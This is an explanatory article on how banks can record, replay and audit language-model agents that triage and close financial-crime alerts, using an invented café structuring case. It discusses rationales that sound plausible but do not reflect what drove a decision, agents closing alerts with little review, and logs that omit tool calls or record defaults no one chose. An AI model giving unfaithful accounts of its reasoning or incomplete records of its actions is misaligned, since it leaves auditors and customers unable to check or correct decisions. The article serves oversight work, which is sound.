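# Auditable reasoning trails for AI-generated investigation alerts, and whether they make the models transparent

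## What is an AI-generated alert, and who needs to check it?

Banks, stock exchanges, corporate security teams and public agencies monitor far more payments, orders, staff messages, logins and benefit claims than people could read. Software picks out the few events that may need investigation and issues an *alert* for each. A *detector* is the rule or statistical model that raises the alert, usually by giving the event a score. Detectors are an old technology, but some systems now add a language model that reads the alert, collects the relevant records, writes an account of what happened, and then either proposes an outcome or carries it out. The phrase "AI-generated alert" covers all these arrangements, and the differences between them matter to anyone who has to check the result.

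Money laundering is the clearest example because US regulators publish the procedure in detail. A bank that suspects a crime files a confidential *suspicious activity report* (SAR) with FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau. In a letter summarised by the law firm Orrick (2026), two members of Congress put the total for 2025 at about 4.8 million SARs, plus some 21.5 million routine reports on large cash transactions. They urged FinCEN to let banks use AI throughout this work.

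### The path of an alert

In an invented example, a café told its bank to expect $20,000 of cash a month. From one Monday to the next, it deposits $9,400, $9,200, $9,700, $8,900, $9,500 and $9,300, one on each business day. The six deposits total $56,000 in eight days.

The amounts look odd because the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA), the law behind both kinds of report, requires a US bank to report cash that totals more than $10,000 in one business day. According to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, the manual that US bank examiners share, the bank adds up a customer's deposits across all its branches and counts weekend deposits towards the next business day. Any two of the café's deposits would therefore have required a report if made on the same day, but they were spread over six days, so none did. Breaking up cash to avoid the report is an offence called *structuring*.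 FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting Structuring* describes nearly the same case, in which a customer deposits $9,900 or so on several days. The bank need not add these deposits together for the cash report, but they still count as structuring if the customer meant to avoid it. Most laundering schemes that begin with cash involve some form of structuring, according to FFIEC.

The condition about intent is hard to check because a deposit record doesn't show why the customer made the deposit. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025, Question 1), issued jointly with the bank regulators, states that deposits near $10,000 do not by themselves oblige a bank to file a suspicious activity report. The bank must file when it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer designed the deposits to evade currency reporting requirements.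 The café's deposits may have an innocent explanation. Its insurer may cover only $10,000 of cash on the premises, and a festival across the road may have tripled its takings.

Detection comes first. FFIEC describes several simple filters, including one that picks out cash transactions between $7,000 and $10,000 and another that picks out smaller sums that add up to, say, $30,000 within 15 days. The café would trip the first on Monday and the second on Thursday, when its running total reaches $37,200. A filter set only for more than $10,000 a day would miss it. More elaborate detectors compare an account with its own history or with similar businesses, so the mismatch between the café's deposits and its declared $20,000 may matter more than the size of any one deposit.

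The $10,000 threshold may also change. Treasury is considering higher reporting thresholds, as PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reported in September, and an amendment to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026) would raise this one to $30,000. Deposits of $9,400 would then be far below the threshold, and the same alert would need a different justification.

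A first-level analyst then reviews the alert, a step called *triage*. Sanction Scanner's *AML Alert Investigation Workflow*, a vendor's description of ordinary practice, allows five to ten minutes for it. The analyst either clears the alert or passes it to a more senior, second-level analyst, who may spend two to eight hours on the customer's history, profile and counterparties. For the café, the second-level analyst would want to see earlier months' deposits, card takings and payments to suppliers, and perhaps to talk to the owner. If the activity still looks suspicious, a designated officer decides whether to file a SAR. The final decision on each alert is recorded as its *disposition*. Sanction Scanner lists the usual ones: close the alert as a false positive, keep a closer watch on the customer, file a SAR, or end the relationship.

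### Three different things called "the reason"

Suppose the café alert reaches the senior analyst and somebody later asks why. One answer is whatever contributed most to the detector's score. That could be the gap between $56,000 and $20,000, the run of amounts above $8,900, or something nobody would guess from the alert, such as a recent account-opening date.

The case file also contains a *rationale*, a language model's written explanation that six deposits just below $10,000 fit a pattern of structuring. The model may never have received the detector's inputs or score. It may have read the transactions and the customer's file and written an explanation that fits them.

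The analyst may have escalated the alert because of the rationale, because she recognised the owner's name from an earlier case, or because her bank escalates every alert above a certain score, regardless of what anyone has written about it.

All of these can be true of the café at once, and none has to cause the others. So if a wrong account-opening date drove the score, an investigator who disproves the structuring theory will clear the café this month and see it flagged again the next. The pieces can also come from different suppliers. Nasdaq Verafin (2026), whose financial-crime software serves more than 2,800 institutions, for example, plans to sell its AI agents as a layer on top of other companies' systems. Such an agent might explain an alert without access to the workings of the detector that raised it.

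When an agent resolves an alert itself, the same model makes the decision and writes the reason for it, so the written reason appears to be the actual reason. Experiments are needed to test whether the text reports what led to the decision.

### From recommending to closing

Until recently, banks used such agents mainly to prepare cases for people. In *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*, Crosman (2026) reports an Omaha bank's statement that agents halve the time it needs to research fraud, sanctions and money-laundering alerts. During 2026, vendors began to offer agents that complete cases themselves. Nasdaq Verafin announced in June that its agents would carry out whole workflows, close false positives on their own and pass on only the alerts that need a person. Each bank would choose how much human review to keep. Verafin's new money-laundering agent would start with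 cash structuring, as in the café's case. The announcement describes a product plan rather than results, since the company expected general availability in the third quarter.

Shield, which sells software for monitoring staff communications at financial firms, added an Alert Closure Agent the same month. Tarre (2026), in *Shield adds AI agents to AmplifAI compliance suite*, describes an agent that reads a flagged message in context, closes the alert if it finds no risk, and records its reasoning. Staff can reopen closed alerts. SymphonyAI followed in September with a platform whose agents can run from semi-autonomous to fully autonomous. Help Net Security's *Symphony Risk Intelligence uses AI agents to streamline financial crime investigations* repeats the company's promise of "a complete audit trail behind every decision". An *audit trail* is the dated record of the data, software versions,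 steps and people behind a disposition. A report that SymphonyAI co-produced found that 76.3% of institutions still review alerts by hand or with only partial automation.

The volume of alerts explains the appeal of AI agents that close them. Shield, which sells such an agent, cites industry data that an average financial institution generates about one million first-level alerts a year, of which fewer than 0.02% go any further. These alerts concern staff messages, not payments. If the figures are right, fewer than 200 alerts a year go on to closer review. At five to ten minutes per alert, the first review alone would take between 83,000 and 167,000 hours a year, though checking a chat message may well take less time than checking a bank account.

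The same figures make it hard to assess an agent that closes alerts. A program that closed every alert without reading it would agree with the human reviewers more than 99.98% of the time. If mistaken closures were as common as escalated alerts, an auditor who checked 1,000 random closures would have about a four in five chance of finding no mistakes. Shield reports a 77.3% reduction in false positives, based on customer evaluations. SymphonyAI reports a reduction of up to 80%, and Nasdaq Verafin reports up to 90% less review work on sanctions alerts. None of the three announcements includes the number of real cases the agents closed by mistake, which a checker would most want to know.

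### Who has to check, and what they need

An investigator needs facts she can verify quickly, such as the six deposits, the declared $20,000, and the source of each statement in the rationale. She can use the rationale as a tip. If it leads her to the right records, she can build her own case from them, and it matters less whether it accurately describes how the detector produced the alert. She also needs to know which records the system didn't examine, because a fluent summary of half the file reads much like a summary of the whole file.

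The internal auditor checks thousands of alerts, especially closed ones, for which FinCEN does not require a bank to document its decision not to file a suspicious activity report. To test whether the bank treated similar cases alike, the auditor needs to know which threshold and model version applied at the time, and who approved the last change. FFIEC expects managers to be able to explain their filters and thresholds, and calls for independent validation of the monitoring system.

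FFIEC tells examiners to focus on whether a bank has an effective decision-making process, and to use individual decisions to test it. It also has them check that the bank has enough staff to handle its alerts and has not adjusted the number of alerts to fit its staff. An agent that closes alerts makes the staffing check harder to interpret, because a short queue may mean that the detector works well or that the agent closes alerts without proper review. Supervisors have also begun to use their own tools. *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (Davis, 2026) reports that agencies use AI to monitor exposures and communication.

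Courts often see less of the reasoning behind an alert than anyone else who checks it. A US bank that receives a subpoena for a SAR must refuse to produce it, or anything that would reveal its existence, unless the request comes from FinCEN, law enforcement or a bank regulator. So the rationale for the café's escalation would probably stay out of a private lawsuit. In a criminal trial for structuring, prosecutors would have to prove the owner's purpose from the deposits and the owner's conduct, not from a model's paragraph about them. But when a welfare agency stops someone's payments after an alert, a court reviewing the decision has to know the agency's actual reason, because a lawful reason written up afterwards would not show why the agency acted.

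Finally, the bank is not allowed to tell the café's owner, or anyone else involved in a reported transaction, that the report exists, and even the absence of a report is confidential. If the bank ends the relationship, he sees only that his account is closed. To contest the decision, he would need to know which fact counted against him (perhaps the $20,000 estimate, if it is three years out of date) and to reach someone with the authority to reconsider. US law on SARs prevents the bank from telling him that fact, so other readers have to check the alert on his behalf.

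### Faithful, plausible and "transparent"

These readers want different things from a reason, and research on language models has terms for the difference. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation *faithful* if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind a model's prediction, and *plausible* if it convinces people. An explanation can have either property without the other. They give the example of a text generator that learns from explanations written by people and produces similar ones, with no guarantee that these match what the model did. They suggest that the worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. The café's rationale could mislead in the same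 way, even though every deposit in it is real.

Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, since anyone who already understood the model would not need an explanation. An explanation can also improve users' decisions without being faithful. In their example, a system highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the better-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would not show how the system reached its answers. So neither an investigator's satisfaction with a rationale nor an improvement in her hit rate is evidence that the rationale is faithful.

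*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), a follow-up by Jacovi and Goldberg, calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue. The warning applies to any vendor whose customers choose the rationales that read best. Researchers can test for faithfulness indirectly, for instance by deleting the facts that an explanation names and seeing whether the decision changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that such tests rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary between tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation of a complex model to be perfectly faithful, and propose asking how faithful an explanation is for a given model and kind of input.

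The word "transparent" blurs this distinction and one more, because it could mean three things about the café alert. It could mean that the alert is *traceable*, meaning that a reader can follow the recorded steps from the deposits and the detector's version to the score, the records the model retrieved, the text it wrote and the person or agent who resolved it. It could mean that the stated reasons are faithful. Or it could mean that the system is *inspectable*, meaning that someone other than its maker can examine its workings, whether those are a line of code or the billions of numerical weights in a language model.

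A plain filter for cash deposits between $7,000 and $10,000 can have all three properties, since the rule is short enough to read and is also the whole reason for the alert. A language model can have some of them without the others. A bank that rents one over the internet may keep a perfect log of the café's alert while knowing little about whether the rationale is faithful and having no access to the weights. A bank that runs a downloadable model on its own machines can examine every weight and still have a false rationale on file. Help Net Security and Tarre relay promises of a complete audit trail and a record of the closure reasoning, both of which are forms of traceability. A stored rationale proves that the model wrote those words on that date, but separate evidence is needed to show that they describe the cause of the closure.

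## What must be recorded so that an alert can be reconstructed later?

An auditor may open the café's file two years after the alert. By then the owner has raised his estimate to $60,000 of cash a month, the bank has replaced its detector, and the analyst who handled the case works elsewhere. To judge whether the bank acted properly, the auditor needs an audit trail, which preserves the facts and the software as they stood in the week of the deposits. If a language model took part, the bank must also keep the model's rationale and intermediate steps, which makes the audit trail a *reasoning trail*.

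Suppose the model proposed keeping a closer watch on the café and the analyst escalated the case instead. A usable record might look like this:

| What the bank stores | The café's entry | Audit question |
|---|---|---|
| Input data, with the time of each reading | Four deposits ($37,200) when the detector ran on Thursday; six ($56,000) when the model read the file on Monday; $20,000 of expected cash | What could the system have known at each point? |
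| Detector version, threshold and score | Cash filter, version 12; alert above $30,000 in 15 days | Did the bank apply the same rule to similar customers? |
| Prompt | The full instructions and the text of the alert | Did the instructions steer the model towards an outcome? |
| Model version and settings | The exact model identifier and every setting sent with the request | Which system wrote this, and could anyone run it again? |
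| Documents retrieved | Account-opening form and structuring policy, with their dates | Did the model read the right file and the policy then in force? |
| Tool calls and results | A search for 12 months of deposits, which returned three | What did the model check, and what did it miss? |
| Rationale | The model's text before anybody edited it | What reason did the system give at the time? |
| Disposition | Model: watch. Final: escalate | What did the bank decide? |
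| Human edits and overrides | The analyst's name, the time, her changes and her reason | Who made the decision, and on what grounds? |

The first row needs two snapshots because the detector and the model read the account on different days. If the bank keeps only the finished case file, the auditor will see six deposits and won't know that four were enough to raise the alert. If the file links to the customer's live profile instead of including a copy, the new $60,000 estimate will replace the old $20,000 one and the alert will look baseless.

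Tool calls need the same care, since the name of a tool shows little about how the model used it. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) describes three runs in which Claude Sonnet 5 handled the same invented data problem. The model called the same four tools in the same order and escalated the problem each time, so a log of tool names would be identical for all three runs. But in the first run it searched the history of earlier fixes with one term and found nothing, while in the other two it used a different term and found an entry covering 50 earlier cases that had ended in escalation.

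Logs can also record settings incorrectly. Khatchadourian, who works at IBM, found several such faults in the records behind his own experiments, which he describes in *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026). The logs for Anthropic's Claude models showed a temperature of zero (temperature controls randomness), but his program had never sent that setting to Anthropic. The program also supplied a default when it couldn't find an allowed decision in a model's answer. For compliance alerts the default was "investigate", and the logs did not mark the substitution. A bank with the same fault could have decisions on file that neither a model nor a person had made. Khatchadourian therefore recommends storing the settings actually sent alongside those requested, and the model's original answer alongside the software's reading of it. Newer models have more settings to store. For instance, OpenAI lets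 developers choose how much effort a model spends on reasoning, with levels that can run from "none" to "max".

These records also have to be linked to one another and kept in the order of the work. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) tested this with 44 run records from AI agents that develop trading strategies. It gave the records to a language model acting as auditor in three forms, with the same number of lookups for each. When the files were linked and in order, the auditor found all the requested evidence and replayed all 44 decisions. It found 43.2% of the evidence when the same files were not organized this way and 27.6% when it had only the final files, and it could not replay any decisions in either case. A patient human auditor might do better with a disordered file, but probably not across thousands of closed alerts.

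Many firms keep messages, reviews and investigations in separate systems, according to TechRadar's *The regulatory readiness problem hiding in plain sight*, an opinion article on the monitoring of staff communications. The article reports that 55% of organisations have basic AI policies, training and review steps, but only 19% have the "logging, retention, detection and scoring controls" needed to prove what happened. The 19% figure is best read as a vendor's estimate of its market, because an executive of Arctera, which sells in this market, wrote the article from the company's own research and gives no sample size or method. The figure also seems to require all four kinds of control, so a firm with excellent logs but no risk scoring would not count.

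Logging more data does not always provide more evidence of how an alert was produced. Oracle's *AI Investigator*, a tool for financial-crime teams, now logs how many tokens (words or parts of words) each component uses and how long it runs. Oracle presents this as a way to track cost and processing. It would help a bank control its budget, but an auditor would still need to know which customer file the model had read.

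### Reading the record and running it again

An auditor can read the stored steps, or run the system again and compare the results. Reading requires only that the files survive, while running the system again, called *replay*, also requires working software and a decision about what to hold fixed.

In a live rerun, the agent calls its tools again. Two years later, it would retrieve the café's $60,000 estimate and might well close the alert, which would show how the bank treats the café today. To test the original decision, the bank has to supply the old data. Khatchadourian calls this a controlled replay and points out that the model may make a tool call it didn't make the first time, such as one for the café's card takings, for which there is no stored result. The bank needs a rule for such calls and should mark the run as different when one occurs.

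A narrower kind of replay leaves the model out. *Reliable Before Profitable* reran the ordinary software and reused the saved proposal from the model that had judged each case. A bank could likewise pass the café model's stored answer, "watch", through the same software and check that the case again goes to an analyst. Ordinary software can repeat its steps exactly, so a different result would point to a fault in the software or the record. This method cannot show whether the model would answer "watch" again.

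### Why the same prompt can give different answers

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the temperature setting controls how it chooses among them. In practice, the same prompt often produces different text even at a temperature of zero, when the model always takes the most probable token.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traces the problem to rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition affects the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts the large numbers first, it gets 0.1. A server usually processes many customers' requests in a batch, and the batch's size can change how the software splits up its sums. The café's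 prompt may therefore get slightly different probabilities on a busy afternoon than at midnight. Most of these differences have no effect, but when two tokens are almost tied, a tiny change can reverse their order. The model then continues from a different word, and the rest of the text may diverge.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". After the company changed the software so that the order of the additions no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 texts were identical.

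The fix slows the system down. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two repeatable versions. A bank that runs its own model could accept that delay for alerts, but a bank that rents a model over the internet depends on the provider to make the change. Moving a model to new machines can also change its output. Yuan et al. (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, measured when outputs diverged across different hardware, software and levels of numerical precision. A bank that hopes to replay its own model should record all three.

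Financial tasks show the same problem. *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) tested five models on three tasks: answering questions about company filings, summarising client information and writing database queries. Each combination was run 16 times, and two outputs counted as identical only if every character matched. At temperature zero, two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and IBM's Granite-3-8B, produced identical text every time. On the questions about filings, Llama-3.3-70B produced identical text in 75% of runs and Mistral-Medium in 56%. GPT-OSS-120B did so in only 12.5% of runs on each of the three tasks.

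The paper's conclusion that banks should use small models for regulated work and that large ones are unsuitable goes further than its evidence. By the paper's confidence interval, 16 identical runs out of 16 are compatible with a true rate of identical outputs as low as 81%. Thinking Machines had already got 1,000 identical texts from a model almost twice the size of GPT-OSS-120B, so size alone does not prevent repeatability. Both authors work at IBM, which makes one of the two top-scoring models. They also acknowledge that they measured repeatability rather than correctness, so a small model could score well while repeating the same poor judgement.

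When an alert is rerun, a change in the decision matters more than a change in wording. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian gave models 50 invented compliance alerts and three tools: a sanctions check, a customer profile and a risk score. The models could escalate, dismiss or investigate each alert. Qwen 2.5 7B made the same decision in all eight runs of every alert. Claude Sonnet 4 made the same decision in all three runs for 41 alerts, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so for 34. So for nearly a third of the alerts, Gemini's recorded decision would depend on which run a bank kept.

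The number of runs affects such scores. A model that gives one answer 90% of the time and a second answer the other 10% has a 73% chance of giving the same answer every time over three runs, but only a 43% chance over eight. Qwen's perfect score over eight runs is therefore stronger evidence of stability than a perfect score over three would be.

Newer models repeat their decisions more reliably than their investigations. In July 2026, Khatchadourian ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of 100 invented cases, half of them compliance alerts, using the providers' default sampling settings, including temperature. On average, 95.1% of GPT-5.6 Terra's runs and 94.2% of Claude Sonnet 5's matched the most common decision for the case, but only 51.5% and 45.0% matched the most common exact sequence of tool calls and inputs. With three runs per case, the lowest possible score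 is 33.3%, so both sequence scores are low on the scale. But the comparison counts a reworded note to a human reviewer as a different sequence, so it overstates how much the runs differed in ways that would matter to an auditor.

A replay that escalates the café again is therefore weak evidence that the model followed the same steps the first time. Stronger evidence has to come from the original record. Replays are more useful for measuring how close the decision was. If two runs in ten close the café alert on the same facts, the bank knows that the case was borderline for the model, however confident the rationale sounds. Agreement between runs doesn't prove that the decision was right, either. In another of Khatchadourian's tests, a small Granite model chose "investigate" three times out of three for a discrepancy of $20, although the rule required escalation for discrepancies of $10 or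 more.

### When the model is no longer available

Khatchadourian and Franco point out that financial firms may have to reproduce an AI-driven decision months or years later. Models rented from a provider change on a similar timescale. Khatchadourian's earlier alert tests used a version of Claude Sonnet 4 with a May 2025 date in its identifier, and by July 2026 he was testing Claude Sonnet 5. If the provider withdraws the old version, its customers cannot replay a decision exactly, however good their records are.

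Sending the old request to a newer model may not work. According to Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*, Claude Opus 4.7 and later models no longer accept a manual thinking setting that earlier models allowed. A bank would have to edit a stored request that used this setting before a newer model would run it, and even then the result would describe the newer model. It makes more sense to run the repeat tests while the original model is still available and store the results with the case.

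With a downloadable model, the bank can keep a copy of the weights. It should identify them precisely, because a label such as "latest" may refer to different weights next year.

Records of an investigation can be deleted while the model is still available. Thomson Reuters' *AI investigation tool* page for CLEAR Investigate says the tool keeps chat history for one year by default and lets users delete it at any time. That is enough for looking up an old search, but a bank with a longer legal retention period needs its own copy, which the user whose work is under review cannot delete.

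### What a hash chain proves

Even a complete record is of little use if the bank could have rewritten it before the audit. A *hash* is a short code that a standard formula, such as SHA-256, calculates from a file. Changing a single character produces a completely different code, and nobody has a practical way to construct a second file with the same one. The sample code in *LLM Output Drift* calculates a SHA-256 hash for each model output. A hash chain goes further and links the entries together. For the café, with invented and shortened codes, it would work like this:

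1. The bank stores the deposits and the $20,000 estimate as the first entry and calculates its hash, 4c1e.
2. It adds 4c1e to the second entry, the model's rationale, and hashes the two together to get 9b07.
3. It adds 9b07 to the third entry, the analyst's override, and gets e2d5.
4. It sends e2d5 to someone outside its control, such as an external auditor.

Suppose an employee later changes $20,000 to $60,000. The first entry no longer produces 4c1e, the code stored in the second entry. The employee could recalculate all three codes, but the last one would then differ from the e2d5 that the external auditor holds. Without the fourth step, anyone with full access to the system could rebuild the chain unnoticed. The bank has to repeat this step often, because entries added since the last code went out can still be changed undetected.

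If the codes match, the auditor knows that nobody has altered the entries since the bank sent out the last code, but not whether the entries were true or complete when the software wrote them. Khatchadourian's logs with the wrong temperature would have passed every check. He makes a similar point about single hashes, which don't establish where a value came from or whether it is correct.

In an experiment in *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian had two small models work through eight arithmetic cases three times each, 48 runs in all. He then deleted tool calls from the records, removing the first call from every run in one version and all calls in another. The damaged records still passed a format check, and they agreed perfectly with one another because the same calls were missing from each. A check for required tools flagged 24 of the 48 runs but missed the cases in which tools were optional. He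 found all 48 by comparing the records with a second log, made by the component that ran the tools.

A bank can make the same comparison. If the customer database's log shows that the agent opened the café's profile at 10:42 and the agent's log doesn't include that lookup, the agent's log is incomplete. The test is better when the two logs are more independent. Khatchadourian's two logs shared a process, so a fault that affected both could have gone unnoticed.

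Vendors tend to advertise protection against later changes to the log. TRM Labs (2026), which makes software for tracing cryptocurrency, promises that its Co-Case Agent will keep every interaction in an "immutable audit log" that investigators can rely on in SAR filings and legal proceedings. Immutability only protects entries that have been recorded, so the customer still has to test whether every tool call reaches the log.

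### When the provider returns only a summary

Many current models write a *chain of thought*, text in which they work towards an answer. The main commercial providers don't usually share it, so it may be missing from the reasoning trail, where an auditor might expect to find it.

Anthropic tells developers that the text they receive is "never the raw chain of thought" but a summary of Claude's reasoning. Many of its models return an empty field by default, so the bank has to request the summary. The earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, whereas Claude 4 models return a summary and an encrypted copy of the full text. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning of its hosted models, but developers can request a summary and obtain an encrypted version of the reasoning to pass back to the model in later turns. OpenAI's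 downloadable gpt-oss models can return their full chain of thought, and *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how.

With a rented model, the café's file would hold the prompt, the tool calls, the final answer, perhaps a summary of the model's reasoning, and possibly an encrypted block that the bank can store but not read. If the model had assumed that the festival doubled the café's takings, and the summary left this out, the bank could not detect the omission from the parts of the file it can read.

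Sometimes the reasoning summary is missing. According to a reply in the OpenAI developer forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, the company internally regards it as a known issue that o3 and o3-pro sometimes omit summaries, particularly when a request includes tools. Triage agents depend on tools, so they are among the systems most likely to be affected. In 2026 another thread, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, confirmed that three GPT-5 models returned empty summaries when developers asked for concise ones, though the "auto" and "detailed" settings still worked. A bank that had chosen "concise" would have kept filing cases without reasoning summaries until somebody noticed.

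An empty field in the café's file could therefore mean that the bank never asked for a summary, that the provider didn't return one, or that the bank's software lost it. The record should show which of these happened, because the auditor would respond differently to each.

### Letting ordinary software produce the findings

A bank can depend less on the model's reasoning by giving the model less to decide. In November 2026, Crystal Intelligence (2026), an Amsterdam company that traces cryptocurrency payments, previewed an agent designed this way, called AI Investigator. An investigator describes a case to the agent and supplies addresses or transactions. The agent plans the work, chooses the tools, ranks the results and looks for gaps, but Crystal's existing engine traces the funds. Each result comes with details such as the transaction identifiers, amounts, times and number of steps. The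 investigator then decides which findings to put on the case graph.

Crystal also promises to log every tool call and decision, export the log with the report, and list whatever the agent couldn't cover. These are the company's own claims about a product it planned to start releasing to customers in December.

If the design works as described, an investigator who doubts a finding can rerun the trace or look up the transactions on the blockchain without knowing why the model chose that trace. She does need to know which version of Crystal's data the engine used, because Crystal may revise its claim that an address belongs to a particular exchange as it learns more. A bank could divide the work in the café's case the same way. The model would only choose which records to examine, and ordinary software would add up the deposits and compare the $56,000 total with the $20,000 estimate, so the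 model could overlook a record but couldn't invent the total.

The Paypers, a trade publication, concludes from Crystal's design that users can trace each finding back to the steps that produced it. But if the model never has the engine follow an address, there is no finding about that address to trace. Evidence from *DFAH-Bench* suggests that two runs of the same case may well follow different steps. Investigators could run a sample of cases several times and compare which addresses the agent examined.

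The same caution applies to Chainalysis, another company that traces cryptocurrency. CoinGeek's *Chainalysis unveils AI agents to fight on-chain crime* reports the company's claim that its agents will always produce the same outcome from the same inputs, rules and data. A tracing engine can meet that standard, but an agent meets it only if the language model also chooses the same steps each time, which Chainalysis's customers would need to test.

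Crystal plans to add report writing to AI Investigator. An investigator will then have to check the model's sentences against the engine's results, because a report can misdescribe a correct trace.

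## What do regulators require firms to record and explain?

The federal agencies that supervise US banks have not issued a binding rule on what records a bank must keep when a language model handles an alert. They have published guidance on practices they consider sound, and one agency has written a framework for its own examiners. The binding duties come from older law. The Bank Secrecy Act requires the café's bank to run an anti-money-laundering program, arrange independent tests of it and report suspicious activity, whatever software the bank uses.

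The agencies' publications so far deal mostly with records, and little in them is compulsory. A rule on alerts could require the bank to record how it handled the café's case. A stricter rule could also require an explanation that an examiner or the owner can follow, and the strictest would require evidence that the explanation is faithful.

### Which parts of the café's alert count as a model?

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced their guidance on *model risk*, the danger that a bank will lose money or make poor decisions by relying on a model. The OCC supervises national banks, and the FDIC insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced a 2011 text and a 2021 statement on models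 that support anti-money-laundering work, but it has no separate section on those models.

The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. This excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software that doesn't apply such theories. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) notes that the 2011 definition was broader. The agencies also exclude generative AI (including language models) and agentic AI, because they consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". Other AI models remain in scope.

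Suppose the café's bank uses all three kinds of software. A fixed rule raises an alert when total cash deposits exceed $30,000 in 15 days. A statistical detector then scores the café against similar businesses, and a language model reads the file and writes the rationale. Only the statistical detector falls under the guidance, so the bank may have a detailed validation report on the score but no comparable report on the rationale that persuaded the analyst.

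This definition is harder to apply in some cases. If the bank chose the $30,000 threshold by analysing thousands of past accounts, the rule arguably rests on statistical theory and so falls within scope. If an agent uses the detector as a tool, the detector is still a statistical model and so in scope, but the guidance doesn't cover the agent's choice to rely on its score or ignore it.

The agencies describe a fairly full program of checks for the detector. They generally regard models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements as riskier than others, so a money-laundering detector should get closer attention than a marketing model. Validators examine its design, assumptions and data, usually before the bank first uses it. They also compare its outputs with what actually happened, and the bank keeps monitoring it as customers and products change. The agencies also want "effective challenge",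 meaning criticism from experts who are independent of the developers and have enough standing to get the model changed.

The comparison with real outcomes is the hardest of these checks for an alert system. A lender eventually learns which borrowers defaulted, but a bank that closes the café's alert may never learn whether the cash was criminal. The bank will therefore have little data on mistaken closures unless it reopens a sample of closed alerts and investigates them properly.

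Explanation plays a small part in the guidance. The agencies accept that evaluating a model's theory may be less practical for some models than other assessments, such as interpretability measures or a comparison with other models. Interpretability measures help a validator understand how the detector behaves in general, but the agencies don't ask the bank to explain the café's particular score to anyone, or to test whether an explanation of it is faithful. They say good documentation helps a bank keep operating and track recommendations and exceptions, but they don't list what a bank should store for each alert.

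In principle, the agencies treat models bought from vendors the same way. They acknowledge that a vendor may withhold its code, data or method, but still consider it sound practice for the bank to understand the model's design and development data and to check its performance. The bank can check performance using its own results, but it depends on the vendor's disclosures to understand the design and development data.

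### How much force the guidance has

The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it is not binding even on them. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC bulletin that accompanied it, states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote to the guidance says the agencies can still act when poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. So an examiner could not criticise the café's bank merely for departing from the guidance when it validated its detector, but could act if the detector failed so badly that the bank stopped reporting suspicious activity.

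The agencies tell banks to rely on their own risk management and governance for language models and agents. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) concludes that bankers must resolve many of their concerns about AI, especially agents, on their own. An opinion piece in the same publication, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks must still address the risks of these systems even though the guidance excludes them. A bank therefore remains responsible for its language model, but the agencies' guidance on models doesn't specify what adequate control would look like.

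According to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, called for an assessment of whether existing guidance on AI is "fit for the future". The three agencies had already promised to issue, "in the near future", a request for information on model risk that would cover generative and agentic AI. In June, CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* described the request as still planned and noted that such requests gather views and impose no rules. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* describes a separate request, published by the FDIC alone, about examinations of banks' information technology. In it, the FDIC asks, among other things, how examiners can tell unsafe adoption of new technology from properly controlled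 experiments.

### The OCC's framework for language models and agents

On 4 November 2026 the OCC, acting on its own, issued a bulletin, *Super Intelligence* (2026), and a framework for its examiners. Following an executive order from September, the OCC (2026) uses "super intelligence" for the technologies that US law previously called artificial intelligence, along with their future potential. The term therefore covers simple programs that summarise bank alerts as well as more powerful systems.

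The framework has 16 components, and the OCC describes it as more applicable to generative and agentic systems. For other models it refers examiners to the April guidance. The two documents therefore divide the café's alert between them:

| Step in the café's alert | April guidance (three agencies) | November framework (OCC only) |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed rule adds up the cash | Excluded, unless statistical, economic or financial theory underpins it | Not the main subject, though a rule-based agent with power to act may pose a high risk |
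| A statistical detector scores the café | Covered | Leaves model-risk principles to the April guidance |
| A language model writes the rationale | Excluded | Covered |
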